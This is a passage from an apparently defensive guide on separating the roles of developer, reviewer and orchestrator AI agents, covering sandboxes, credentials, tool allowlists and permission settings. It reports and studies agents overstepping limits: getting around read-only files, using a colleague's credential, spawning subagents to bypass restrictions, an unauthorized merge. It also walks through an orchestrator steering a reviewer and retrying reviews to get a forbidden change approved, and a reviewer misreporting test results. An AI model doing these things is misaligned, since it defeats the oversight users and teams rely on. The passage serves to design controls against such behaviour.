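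These figures also allow a rough comparison with the models that had only a prompt. On attempts to get past the rules, the models' 94.7% compares with 7.7% for the deployed system. For openly dangerous operations, the models' 78.1% is best compared with the deployed system's less prominent "false allow" rate of 23.0% (17 of the 74 cases), because that rate, like the models' figures, counts requests for confirmation as permission. The models were tested on a smaller sample of cases, so the comparison shows which did better but not exactly by how much.

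The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the attack commands against the real sandbox. Five of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect, a rate of 7.6%. The close match is partly luck, because none of the five attacks that the model predicted would succeed did. A more convincing paired test ran 88 commands with and without the sandbox. Turning the sandbox off let through 45 commands that it had blocked, and no command got through only when it was on.

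Three of the five successful commands deleted files inside the workspace, where the agent was allowed to write. Another deleted a file outside the workspace, on a different disk volume, even though the sandbox refused writes there. A team that tests a sandbox should test deletion separately from writing.

#### What it cost, and what went wrong

The deployed system refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%). The uncorrected figure was 20.4%, because the sandbox model had misclassified five read-only tasks as writes. The gate refused none of the 54. Jing attributes the refusals to a mismatch between the two layers, because the gate permitted work in the temporary area while the sandbox allowed writes only in the session's working directory. A team could therefore probably avoid many of these refusals by giving both layers the same boundaries.

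The gate uses no model tokens, whereas the three models cost an average of $0.22 per decision. The gate's speed depends on the size of the log. Finding a recent approval among 50,000 entries took 164 milliseconds until Jing changed the search to start from the newest entry, which cut the time to under one millisecond.

The benchmark also exposed four defects, none of which Jing had found by reviewing the design:

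- A programming error made the gate refuse two types of structured action every time. This looked like strictness, but the feature was simply broken.
- When several processes wrote to the log at once, entries disappeared. The loss was 9.66% with two writers and 31.32% with eight, until Jing added a file lock.
- Approvals didn't cover the exact bytes. In a live test, two of seven altered scripts deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven ran.
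- An agent could use the same approval twice.

The first and last did not show up in the overall scores. Someone reading the source code might have caught the programming error, but the reusable approval produced an ordinary-looking log entry and was discovered only when a test tried to use it again.

The study is limited to one author's tests on one Windows machine with one command shell. Its most important omission for separation of duties is collusion between agents. The results show that a gate and a sandbox can restrain one agent, but not whether a developer agent could get a reviewer agent to approve something it shouldn't.

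### The operating-system sandbox

Command rules check the command an agent asks to run, while a sandbox restricts the running process and any process it starts. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. If a test script contains a hidden command to write outside the permitted folders, the sandbox blocks the write, even if the command that ran the script looked harmless.

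The sandbox's defaults suit a developer better than a reviewer. According to Anthropic, the sandbox is off until someone turns it on. Once on, it lets commands write to the working directory and read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Even with the sandbox working as intended, a reviewer in the developer's working directory could use `sed` to change the expected number in the login test.

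Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its editing tools follow the permission rules instead, and connected services on the same machine run with the user's full access. All subagents in a session share one sandbox configuration, so giving the reviewer a stricter sandbox than the developer requires running the reviewer in a separate session.

By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, and it can offer to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes the program exit if the sandbox can't start, and setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false removes the retry. Administrators can enforce both settings for everyone. The University of Vermont warns its users that personal settings can still widen what sandboxed commands may read, although nobody can override an administrator's deny rule. Anthropic provides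 another setting, `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, that prevents personal settings from widening read access.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Even a short list of approved sites can allow too much, because an agent could upload stolen data to a site such as `github.com`.

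Sandboxed commands can't write to the project's `.claude/agents` folder, which holds agent definitions, or to Claude Code's settings files. A developer agent therefore can't use its shell to rewrite the reviewer's instructions, although the team still has to restrict the editing tools separately.

Turning on the sandbox takes a few minutes, but finding out what it breaks takes longer. Anthropic lists Docker as incompatible with it, many database clients can't connect from inside the sandbox, and git on macOS can't reach a server over SSH. Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended pipelines. A container or virtual machine around the whole harness also confines the editing tools and the connected services.

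### A reviewer that has to run tests

A reviewer that only reads code doesn't need a shell, but one that runs tests needs a shell and some write access, because compilers produce files, test tools save caches, and many tests create temporary data. The tests are also the developer's code, so the reviewer's limits must apply to them too, which a list of allowed tools can't ensure.

One solution is to make the repository read-only and give the reviewer a separate scratch area. Codex has the necessary settings in its permission profiles, a beta feature that OpenAI's *Permissions* describes. A profile for this purpose could look like this:

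```
default_permissions = "test-reviewer"

[permissions.test-reviewer]
extends = ":read-only"

[permissions.test-reviewer.filesystem]
":tmpdir" = "write"

[permissions.test-reviewer.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The profile starts from the built-in read-only policy, then allows writing in the temporary folder and blocks access to `.env` files, which often contain passwords. Commands have no network access unless the profile turns it on. If any loaded configuration file still contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex normally uses that setting and ignores the profile. OpenAI's own sample reviewer uses `sandbox_mode`, so a team should pick one system and remove the other.

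With this arrangement, the reviewer can't alter the tests it runs, at least not in the repository. But some projects write their build files next to the source code, and their tests will fail until someone redirects that output to the scratch area.

The other solution, which works with almost any project, is to give the reviewer a disposable copy of the code. A script outside the reviewer's control fetches the head commit into a new folder or container that holds no credential for pushing. The reviewer can then build, run and even edit anything there, including trying out a possible fix to confirm that it has understood a bug. When it finishes, the pipeline keeps the written findings and deletes the rest.

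Claude Code's `isolation: worktree` setting can automatically create a copy as a worktree, which is an extra working directory attached to an existing repository. Anthropic notes that the new worktree starts from the repository's default branch, so a reviewer that doesn't switch to the head commit will test the code without the change. A worktree also shares its branches and history with the original repository, and Anthropic's sandbox permits writes to that shared data so that git can make commits. A reviewer could therefore still move the developer's local branch. A separate clone doesn't share this data, so it is better for keeping the roles apart.

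Giving the reviewer a disposable copy of the code protects the developer's files, but the reviewer's report can still be false. The reviewer could change a test in its copy and then report that it passed. The merge gate should therefore rely on test results from a separate server that runs the tests on the unmodified head commit, and the reviewer's account of the tests should count only as an opinion.

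### Separate credentials

The last layer is on the server, beyond the reach of the agent's tools and the machine it runs on. Four days after the unauthorized merge in Whelk, Grazier replaced the written ban with a server permission. An agent that asks to merge now gets `permission_denied`, and by 17 November, seven weeks later, no agent had merged again. The ban on comments was still only a sentence in a file. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and one earlier violation is a small baseline. But the block doesn't depend on the agent's behavior, because the server refuses to merge whatever the agent's reason for asking.

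A credential limits only actions that go through the server that checks it. Restricting the reviewer's token can stop the reviewer from merging, but not from deleting local files or reading a customer database on the same network. Giving the reviewer a separate token also does little if the reviewer's shell can read the developer's token.

Keeping tokens apart therefore also depends on the sandbox. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so a team must name each file and environment variable that commands shouldn't see, and choose `deny` or `mask` for it. With `deny`, the sandbox blocks the file or removes the variable. With `mask`, a command sees only a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox inserts the real token when the command contacts an approved site.

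Masking prevents an agent from stealing a token, but the agent can still use it. A reviewer with a masked developer token can push code, so the right setting for separation of duties is `deny`.

Separate credentials take more work than prompts or tool lists. Each role needs its own account or app registration, someone has to store and renew the keys, and the pipeline has to deliver each key only to the process that needs it. A small team may not want to do this for every agent. The first credential to isolate is the one that can approve or merge, because an agent without it can't put its own work on a properly protected branch, even if it escapes every other limit.

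## How an agent comes to hold more power than its role name says

Anthropic's guide to subagents includes two agents named `code-reviewer`. One has the tools `Read`, `Glob` and `Grep`, and the other also has `Bash`.

The agent with three tools can't change anything directly. It can affect the code only if the orchestrator acts on its report. The agent with `Bash` can change any file that the user's account can write to, unless something outside the tool list stops it.

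Anthropic introduces one version of the agent with `Bash` as "a read-only subagent that reviews code without modifying it". In all, the guide has five definitions with this name:

| Where the `code-reviewer` appears | Tools | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a definition file | `Read`, `Glob`, `Grep` | Nothing directly |
| Example for the command line | `Read`, `Grep`, `Glob`, `Bash` | Whatever a shell command can change |
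| "Read-only" sample reviewer | `Read`, `Grep`, `Glob`, `Bash` | Whatever a shell command can change |
| Example of an agent with memory | No `tools` field | Whatever the inherited tools can change |
| Example of an agent with hooks | No `tools` field | The same, although a script checks its shell commands |

Each time the agent edits a file, the hook example also runs a linter, which checks code for errors and poor style. A reviewer that never edited files would not need this step.

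### Tools that the definition doesn't mention

A subagent definition in Claude Code requires only a `name` and a `description`. If it has no `tools` field, the subagent inherits nearly every tool in the main conversation, including the shell, the editing tools and all connected services. The instructions may still forbid edits, which makes the file look restrictive to a quick reader. Writing a `tools` allowlist for every agent, even one that needs broad access, prevents this.

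An agent with `Bash` or `PowerShell` in its tool list can edit files even without edit tools, as the earlier `sed` command showed, so a reviewer that doesn't have to run anything should not have a shell.

The `memory` field can also add tools. It gives an agent a notes folder that persists between conversations, and Claude Code automatically enables `Read`, `Write` and `Edit` so the agent can manage the notes. A reviewer with three tools can gain two editing tools because someone wanted it to remember the project's conventions. Anthropic mentions no rule that confines these tools to the notes folder, so designers should assume they work elsewhere too. It is safer to put the conventions in an ordinary file that the reviewer can read.

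Claude Code sometimes runs a review without using the reviewer's definition. The main agent can start a fork, a subagent that copies the whole conversation and has the same tools as its parent. If it forks itself to review a change, the reviewer has the developer's tools and has seen the developer's reasoning. Soldani lists this kind of inheritance among the main risks of delegation. A deny rule for `Agent(fork)` prevents the main agent from forking itself.

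### The session around the agent

A definition can set `permissionMode`, which determines whether the harness approves an action, refuses it or asks a person. For a reviewer, a designer might choose `plan`, which Anthropic describes as read-only exploration. But the main conversation's mode can override this choice:

| Mode of the main conversation | Mode of the reviewer |
|---|---|
| `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` or `auto` | The same as the main conversation, whatever the definition says |
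| `plan` | `plan` |
| `default` or `dontAsk` | Usually the one in the definition |

If a user switches to `acceptEdits` to avoid approving each of the developer's edits, the reviewer also runs in `acceptEdits`. A reviewer with an editing tool can then change files in the working directory without the user's approval.

A reviewer is exposed to this problem if its definition sets a mode but no tool allowlist. The allowlist is the better limit because a more permissive mode doesn't give an agent tools that the list leaves out. The team can also run the reviewer in its own session with `claude --agent code-reviewer`, which applies the agent's tool restrictions to the whole session and lets the team choose a separate mode for it.

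Even when a permission mode stays in force, its checks may be weak. Tu and Tu (2026) report in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* that Anthropic found users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. In `auto` mode, a classifier makes many of these decisions instead. It missed 17% of 52 selected actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

### Settings that have no effect

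Claude Code ignores any field it doesn't recognize, without reporting an error. If someone writes `disallowed_tools` instead of `disallowedTools`, the agent keeps every tool on that list. Recent versions list unrecognized fields in the debug log, which a user can turn on with `claude --debug`. Misspelled tool names are less dangerous, because Claude Code usually refuses to start an agent if no entry in `tools` matches a real tool.

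Correctly spelled fields can also have no effect. When an agent comes from a plugin, a package of extensions that users can install, Claude Code ignores its `permissionMode`, `hooks` and `mcpServers` fields. Anthropic does this for security, but it can remove a restriction. If a plugin's reviewer agent has `Bash` and relies on a hook to block writes, it still has shell access, but the hook doesn't run. Copying the agent's file into the project's or user's agents folder makes the fields work.

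Hooks in a project's agent files run only after someone has accepted a trust dialog for the folder. Until then, the agent runs without them, and Claude Code records the problem only in the debug log. An unattended session that a pipeline starts with `claude -p` doesn't count as trusted, so a hook could work on an engineer's laptop, where the folder is trusted, and never run on the build server. Hooks in definitions passed with the `--agents` option don't need the dialog, so this option is a better way to supply the reviewer in an automated pipeline.

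### Two definitions with one name

Claude Code identifies a project or user agent by the `name` field alone. If several definitions share a name, it takes the one from the highest-priority location:

1. The organization's managed settings
2. The `--agents` option on the command line
3. The project's `.claude/agents/` folder
4. The user's `~/.claude/agents/` folder
5. An installed plugin

If an engineer has a three-tool `code-reviewer` in the user folder and opens a project that defines its own `code-reviewer` with `Bash`, Claude Code uses the project's version. If two files in the same project folder both define a `code-reviewer`, the choice depends on the order in which the file system lists them, so two machines could run different reviewers from the same repository. A project can also replace `Explore`, the built-in read-only agent, by defining an agent with that name.

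In programs built on the same harness, an agent definition in the program's code takes precedence over a file with the same name, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. An engineer could therefore restrict the agent's permissions in the file without changing what the agent can do.

A formatting error can also give an agent more power than intended. If Claude Code can't parse the settings at the top of an agent's definition file, it skips the file without reporting this in the session. A more permissive agent with the same name, stored in a lower-priority location, can then take its place.

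Claude Code's `/doctor` command reports duplicate names within a folder. An organization can control which reviewer runs by putting its definition in managed settings, which override definitions in all other locations. A small team can at least avoid `code-reviewer`, which people copy from Anthropic's examples, and choose a name that nobody else is likely to use.

### The right to start a stronger agent

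A reviewer with no editing tools can still cause edits if it can start an agent that has those tools. By default, Claude Code lets subagents start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. The built-in `general-purpose` agent has every tool available to subagents, and Anthropic says Claude Code also uses it when a request doesn't specify an agent type. A reviewer with `Read, Grep, Glob, Agent` can therefore do nearly as much as the developer.

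The reliable way to stop a reviewer from starting other agents is to leave `Agent` out of its tools. A team can also turn off nesting for the whole session by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH` to 1. Writing `Agent(researcher)` limits an agent to starting researchers only if that agent runs the main conversation. In a subagent's definition, Claude Code ignores the part in parentheses and allows any type of agent.

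The `SendMessage` tool needs similar care, because an agent that has it can restart a finished developer agent by sending it a message.

Cursor's Ask mode should be read-only, but a report on Cursor's forum, *Ask mode uses a subagent to bypass restrictions of Ask mode*, describes an agent in that mode starting a shell subagent to query a local database. The user had to stop it by hand. This is one person's account, but the cause is plausible, because restrictions on an agent's tools don't apply to an agent it starts unless the harness passes them on.

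### Shared files and credentials

Agents with different tool lists may still share a disk. Separate worktrees reduce the risk of interference only if something keeps each agent in its own. *Parallel agents writes to the root repository instead of the worktree*, another Cursor report, describes an agent that edited the main repository instead of its assigned worktree. When the user asked why, the agent replied that its instructions told it to stay in the worktree and that it had made a mistake. A model's account of its own error is weak evidence, but the edit shows that nothing blocked the agent from writing to the main repository.

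Claude Code checks shell commands from an agent with `isolation: worktree` and blocks those it detects would run in the main copy. But if a user has turned on agent teams, a feature for coordinating several sessions, the main agent can start a named subagent as a "teammate". The teammate then works in the main session's directory, even if its definition sets `isolation: worktree`.

A developer agent that can edit a reviewer's memory file can change the reviewer's instructions without touching its definition, because Claude Code adds the beginning of an agent's memory file to its system prompt. Anthropic recommends storing this memory in the project, where the team can keep it under version control. A reviewer should have no project memory, or the team should protect the memory folder as carefully as the definitions.

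Two roles can also merge by sharing a connection to an outside service. If a subagent's definition refers to an existing service by name, such as `github`, the subagent uses the main session's connection. A developer and a reviewer that both do this act on GitHub under the same identity, so the reviewer's definition should set up a separate connection with its own credential.

### Access granted for one step

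An agent's power can also grow during a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title term for temporary access that outlasts the reason for granting it.

In the paper's example, an agent has to add a timeout option to `src/api.py`. It starts with access to that file, its test and the command that runs the test. It discovers that the option must also pass through `src/serialization.py`, so it asks for access to that file too. The request is legitimate and the agent makes the change. Once the tests pass, the agent no longer needs the second file, but an ordinary allowlist would let it keep that access for the rest of the session.

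Santos-Grueiro built Portico, a system that removes access left over from earlier stages of an agent's task. Each grant produces a handle, a reference that works only for one file, one action and one stage. When a trusted event such as a passing test ends the stage, Portico withdraws the handle and refuses any later attempt to use it.

For comparison, Santos-Grueiro ran a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Portico rejected all ten later attempts to reuse the access, while the comparison system allowed all ten. That difference follows almost directly from the design, so it doesn't show how often agents reuse old access in practice. The more useful result is that Portico completed the tasks just as well despite withdrawing access. But the method requires someone to specify in advance what the agent may request and which event ends each grant.

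When a background subagent in Claude Code asks for permission, the user can approve that one call or approve it for the session. Anthropic explains that a session approval applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. If a user approves a command for the reviewer this way, the orchestrator gains the approval too. Users can limit this by approving single calls where possible and starting a new session for the next task.

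### Bugs in the enforcement

A correct definition still depends on the harness to enforce it. In January 2026, *Subagent readonly flag doesn't work*, a report on Cursor's forum, described a subagent in version 2.4.21 that edited code when the user asked it to, despite its `readonly` setting. A staff member asked for the definition file and the exact prompt, but the thread closed automatically with no diagnosis or fix.

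The setting did block writes in a later version. In *Explore sub-agents silently cannot complete file-writing tasks (e.g. write to /tmp)*, TomO reported that read-only subagents in version 3.6.21, built in May 2026, couldn't write anywhere. Cursor's staff confirmed that this was intended. This suggests that the January problem had gone by then, but it's unclear whether Cursor fixed a bug or the first user had made a mistake in the definition.

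Claude Code's rules have changed between versions too. Before version 2.1.238, it started outside services defined in a project's agent files without checking whether the user trusted the folder. Versions before 2.1.267 don't stop a subagent from choosing `bypassPermissions` for itself when the main conversation is in a stricter mode. A team should therefore record which version it tested and repeat the test after an update.

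### How often definitions set limits

The best available count is still Madatha's figure of about 0.5%, from 10,008 public GitHub repositories. That figure includes general instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which have no field for a tool list, so the share among files that define a particular agent could be much higher.

Teams also rarely revise these files. Madatha found that 58% had only one commit. Their median age was only four months, but even after adjusting for age, teams changed them less often than GitHub workflow files. A reviewer's definition that starts out too permissive may well stay that way.

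When people copy an agent definition, they copy any mistakes in it along with its name. Madatha also reports that 10.1% of the configuration files studied were exact copies of files in other repositories, after adjusting for forks. But about four fifths of all the files were GitHub workflows, so this figure doesn't measure how often people copy agent definitions.

### How often agents use power they don't need

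Excess power does no harm until an agent uses it. Tu and Tu measure this by comparing the authority an agent exercises with the authority its task requires. They score both from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting a wide area and leaving lasting changes. For each dimension:

```
excess = max(authority used - authority needed, 0)
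```

If the task is to read a bug report and suggest a fix, editing the code counts as excess, but reading the report does not. The measure also includes attempts that the environment blocks.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents choose tools with more power than they need. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with three limited tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete it. The limited tools fail at first with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. An agent makes an over-privileged choice if it uses a powerful tool before trying all the limited ones.

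Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. On the coding tasks, rates ranged from 6.0% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 65.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Newer models have replaced many of these, so the range is more useful than any single model's score.

Agents were more likely to use a powerful tool after limited ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 tasks. It switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one limited tool, and in 35 after trying two. Tools often fail in software work, so a few runs in which an agent doesn't use its extra access are poor evidence that it won't use it later.

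Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, looked for agents that go beyond what the user asked. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another model continue it by playing the user and writing the tools' responses. Three models each faced three situations in all 100 sessions, for a total of 900 audits. Lim and Neo then repeated one situation with a written rule:

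| Situation | What counted as going too far | Cases per 100 audits |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | The agent changes files | 6 to 31, depending on the model |
| The agent's credential fails and a colleague's is nearby | The agent uses the colleague's credential | 1 to 6 |
| A file the agent needs to edit is read-only | The agent gets around the protection | 87 to 94 |
| The file is read-only and a written rule forbids changing it | The agent gets around the protection | 0 for two models, 13 for Kimi K3 |

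The situation where the user only asks questions is closest to a reviewer's work. A reviewer asked "why is this slow?" should explain the problem, but some agents changed the code. A human checker disagreed with the automated judge in three of ten sampled cases, because the agents had changed only comments or documents. Such edits may be harmless in an ordinary coding session, but a read-only reviewer shouldn't make them either.

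The 87 to 94 cases are harder to interpret because an agent could reasonably mistake a read-only file for a broken permission. The credential figures may be too low because some agents never came across the colleague's credential. The tool responses were simulated, so the audits measure what models try to do but not what a real harness would have allowed.

### What helps when the power stays available

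The written rule worked better in these audits than the prompt in Jing's tests, where models approved most dangerous operations. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting around the file protection, although zero cases in 100 is still consistent with a true rate of about 3%. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a similar result from Qu and colleagues. In a pilot with 76 pairs of tasks, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't state what was out of scope, and in none when it did.

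Telling agents how powerful their tools are also helps. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran ToolPrivBench on eight models with a short note added to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The notes reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. Notes about response times in the same format had no such effect, so the benefit came from the information about privilege and not just from the extra text.

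On most models, though, the notes mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. ToolPrivBench's main measure doesn't count a switch made after every limited tool has failed once, even though a second attempt would have succeeded. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also measured the share of tasks that agents completed without any powerful tool. Combining the notes with an instruction to use the least privilege raised this share on seven of the eight models. The best result was a rise from 18.8% to 51.1%, which still left nearly half of that model's tasks either unfinished or completed with a powerful tool.

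Training can reduce excess authority further. Tu and Tu trained a small model on 1,500 tasks that penalized excess authority. On 500 other tasks, the share of episodes with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the model completed more of the work. They tested the best of three training runs, so a typical run might do less well. They conclude that such training doesn't replace permission checks and sandboxes. For a reviewer, removing the tool is still the simplest measure, because the model's learned behavior then matters much less.

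### When read-only is too strict

A role can also have too little access. TomO wanted three read-only agents to examine different parts of a large change and write their findings to separate files in `/tmp`. The main agent would then combine the findings. Cursor blocked the writes, and the main agent found out only when it couldn't find the files.

Cursor's staff suggested returning the findings in each agent's final message or setting `readonly: false`. Using the final message works well for short reports, but long reports from several agents can fill the main agent's context. Setting `readonly: false` lets the agents save their findings, but it also lets them change source code, subject only to Cursor's ordinary permission rules. The user needed the agents to write to only one folder, and this setting can't limit writing to a folder.

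People are under even more pressure to loosen a reviewer's limits when it doesn't work at all. *Subagents that are configured as read-only fail to start*, another report on Cursor's forum, describes read-only agents failing on even trivial requests while most other types still worked. Someone with a deadline could get the reviewer running again by giving it write access, then forget to remove that access.

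Many reviewers don't need to write files. The reviewer in Abdo and Brom's workflow had only read-only tools and returned its findings to the agent that called it. In the four projects with surviving reports, its first reviews found problems serious enough to block 15 of 20 documents, such as specifications and plans. If a report is too long to return this way, the reviewer needs write access only to a scratch folder, or a script outside the agent can save the reviewer's final message to a file.

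Having a model write an agent's definition doesn't reliably produce the right permissions. Tu and Tu describe a benchmark, AuthBench, in which leading models had to work out the permissions for a task. The models left out access the task required and granted access it didn't need. If a model writes the reviewer's definition, it should therefore be checked to confirm that the reviewer can deliver its report and can't change the code.

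## Limiting what the orchestrator can do through other agents

A short tool list can restrict a reviewer quite well, because a reviewer only has to read code and return an opinion. It restricts an orchestrator much less, because an orchestrator's job is to get other agents to act. In the test environment of *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), for example, the orchestrator selects the subagents, sets the scope of their work, and decides who verifies it and whether to adopt it.

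The orchestrator also controls what information the other agents receive. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, a parent agent passes only a prompt to a new subagent, unless the subagent is a fork. The parent can also override the model set in the subagent's definition. A team can prevent this by forcing every subagent to use one model, but then the reviewer can't use a different model from the developer.

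*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes similar control in a system whose agents write computer-checked proofs. Its orchestrator sets each subagent's role, instructions, background notes, files and model, and the subagent can't read the orchestrator's conversation. This keeps the subagent focused, but in a code review it would also keep the reviewer from noticing what the orchestrator had left out.

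### One change, with the orchestrator on both sides

Suppose the team from the login example gives its orchestrator two tools, `Read` and `Agent(developer, reviewer, merger)`. The developer, reviewer and merger have separate credentials for writing, approving and merging code, respectively, and the `main` branch requires an approval before a merge. The user asks for a new test and a lock after five failed logins, and wants the password-reset code left unchanged.

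1. The orchestrator briefs the developer, which reports that users who reset their password remain locked out.
2. The orchestrator tells the developer to fix this in `reset.py`, against the user's instruction. The fix sets the failure count to zero whenever someone requests a reset, so an attacker can guess four passwords, request a reset and guess four more.
3. The orchestrator asks the reviewer to check that `login.py` locks an account after five failures. It calls the edit to `reset.py` routine and doesn't mention that the user ruled it out.
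4. The reviewer finds `login.py` correct and approves the pull request with its own GitHub account.
5. The orchestrator tells the merger that the pull request is ready. The approval satisfies the merge gate, so the merge succeeds.

In this example, the orchestrator never edited a file or used a GitHub credential, and every other agent stayed within its role. An orchestrator could do all this without malice, either because it was trying to finish the task or because an attacker had planted instructions in a file it read.

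A careful reviewer might have opened `reset.py` anyway and objected. The orchestrator could then have started another reviewer with a narrower brief. Claude Code lets 20 subagents run at once by default, so second opinions are easy to get. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) notes that a reviewer's later review supersedes an earlier one, so if both reviewers use the same account, the second review replaces the first.

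The k-principal rule catches this problem only if each agent's permission set includes the powers it can use through others. If P(a) is the set of powers that agent a holds itself, its effective set E(a) is:

```
E(a) = P(a) ∪ P(b1) ∪ P(b2) ∪ ...
       for every agent b that a can direct, itself or through others
```

The orchestrator's own set contains none of the three powers, but its effective set is {write, approve, merge}. The pipeline therefore fails for k = 2, even though no credential allows more than one step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that the authority available to a workflow depends on all the principals and services involved.

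Manji describes a real pipeline with even less separation at the London startup Bashi AI. An orchestrator session wrote briefs, integrated results and merged pull requests, at one point seven in 58 seconds. Another session reviewed and approved pull requests. Both used the technical lead's GitHub account, so they were a single principal even though they divided the work.

### Which power to take away

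The orchestrator in the example can choose the reviewer, write its brief, report its verdict and trigger the merge. Removing one of these powers has quite different effects depending on which it is:

| Power removed | What the orchestrator can still do | Does this break its control in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reviewer | Give the assigned reviewer a misleading brief | No |
| Writing the brief | Ask for repeated reviews | Yes, if it can't discard an objection |
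| Relaying the verdict | Obtain a real approval with a misleading brief | No |
| Merging | Obtain the approval that lets someone else merge | Only if whoever merges also examines the change |

An orchestrator that writes the reviewer's brief can steer the reviewer away from particular files, so this is the power to remove. If the reviewer instead receives the user's request and the full diff from a source the orchestrator can't edit, it can see when a change touches code the user wanted left alone, though it might still miss a flaw.

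This works because the reviewer records its approval directly on GitHub. If the reviewer only returned a verdict to the orchestrator, and the merger relied on the orchestrator's report, the orchestrator could report an approval that never happened. The team would then have to remove the orchestrator's power to relay the verdict as well.

In Claude Code, the parent agent may summarize a subagent's report. Anthropic suggests telling the parent to preserve the wording, but the parent may not follow that instruction. Claude Code stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file, so a program can read the reviewer's exact words there. The program can also confirm that the review took place by checking for a call to the `Agent` tool.

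Removing the orchestrator's permission to merge changes nothing if GitHub merges approved pull requests automatically, and little if a person merges them based only on the orchestrator's summary. A person who reads the diff before merging breaks the orchestrator's control by acting as another reviewer.

Even with a fixed brief, an orchestrator could repeat a review until the reviewer approves the change. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain flaw 20% of the time. If its runs were independent, the chance that at least one of five would approve the change would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower, but retrying would still make a bad change more likely to be approved. An objection should therefore stand until the code changes or a party outside the orchestrator's control withdraws it.

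### Four ways to arrange the work

Designers have several alternatives to an orchestrator that both directs the work and holds tools of its own:

| Design | Who briefs the reviewer | Who can apply a change |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator only delegates | The orchestrator | The agents it directs |
| Only the orchestrator has tools | The orchestrator | The orchestrator |
| A fixed program replaces the orchestrator | The program | The program, or agents it starts |
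| The repository starts the review | A workflow on the protected branch | Whoever may merge once the gate is satisfied |

#### An orchestrator that only delegates

Without editing tools or a shell, an orchestrator can't quietly do the developer's work itself. It also can't act directly on a malicious instruction it reads, though it can pass the instruction on to other agents.

OpenClaw, another harness, supports this design. Normally, its subagents inherit the tool restrictions of the agent that started them, so an agent that can't edit files can't hand editing work to a coder. The operator can make an exception with the `delegateToolsTo` setting. In OpenClaw's example, an `intake` agent can't run commands or edit files, but can delegate such work to a `coder` agent. The coder can't pass this exception on to a third agent.

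The blog post *500 years of accounting* goes further and argues that only the coordinator should decide when work is done, because it originated the task and knows the intent. In a coding pipeline, however, the task usually comes from a user. The orchestrator in the login example had the user's instruction but left it out of the reviewer's brief. An orchestrator that delegates everything and accepts the result has the same control over both sides of the review, even without editing tools.

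The orchestrator in *ATM* (2026), a design for several agents writing code together, is called a Captain. It may decide which agent implements, validates or reviews a task, but not which changes the system admits. Separate policies govern writing and access to Git.

#### An orchestrator that alone holds tools

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes the opposite arrangement in a system that improves the prompts of other AI agents. Only its orchestrator can run evaluations, read or write files and apply changes. A critic diagnoses failures, an optimizer drafts a change to the prompt and an auditor grades the draft. These three have no tools and can't start other agents.

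Wahi defends this as a single auditable point that every consequential action must pass through. Before the auditor reads a draft, ordinary code limits the number of edits and added examples, scans for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the prompt still has a valid format. The auditor can't overrule these checks if they reject a draft. If the auditor approves the draft, the orchestrator applies it, runs the evaluation again and reverses the change if the pass rate has fallen.

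In about 50 rounds, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. The auditor had approved six of these that made the results worse, one of which cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence for letting tests overrule an auditor that only reads text.

The figures don't show what happens when the orchestrator goes wrong. Wahi argues that no single bad component can complete a corrupt change, which is plausible for the three agents without tools. But the orchestrator can write files, and it supplies everything the auditor reads. Unless a separate program runs the checks and applies the change, the orchestrator could skip the auditor or leave out the cases that the change breaks. Having a single point of control makes auditing easier, but the audit has to cover the orchestrator too.

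#### A fixed program

Much of an orchestrator's work in a review is routine. A program can start the same reviewer for every change, attach the request and diff, and read the verdict. Text in a source file can't make the program skip a step. Anthropic's `Workflow` tool supports this approach by moving the coordination into a script that runs outside the model's conversation.

The merge program must also handle unclear reviews safely. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime in which a reviewer model judges risky tool calls. The runtime takes the verdict from the first line beginning with `VERDICT:` and treats a reply without such a line as unsafe. The merge program could do the same, so that a vague or incomplete review never counts as an approval.

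A fixed script can't easily adapt to an unusual task, such as a change that needs a database specialist. It also adds little protection if the orchestrator can write or edit it, so the script belongs on the protected branch with the merge rules.

#### Review started by the repository

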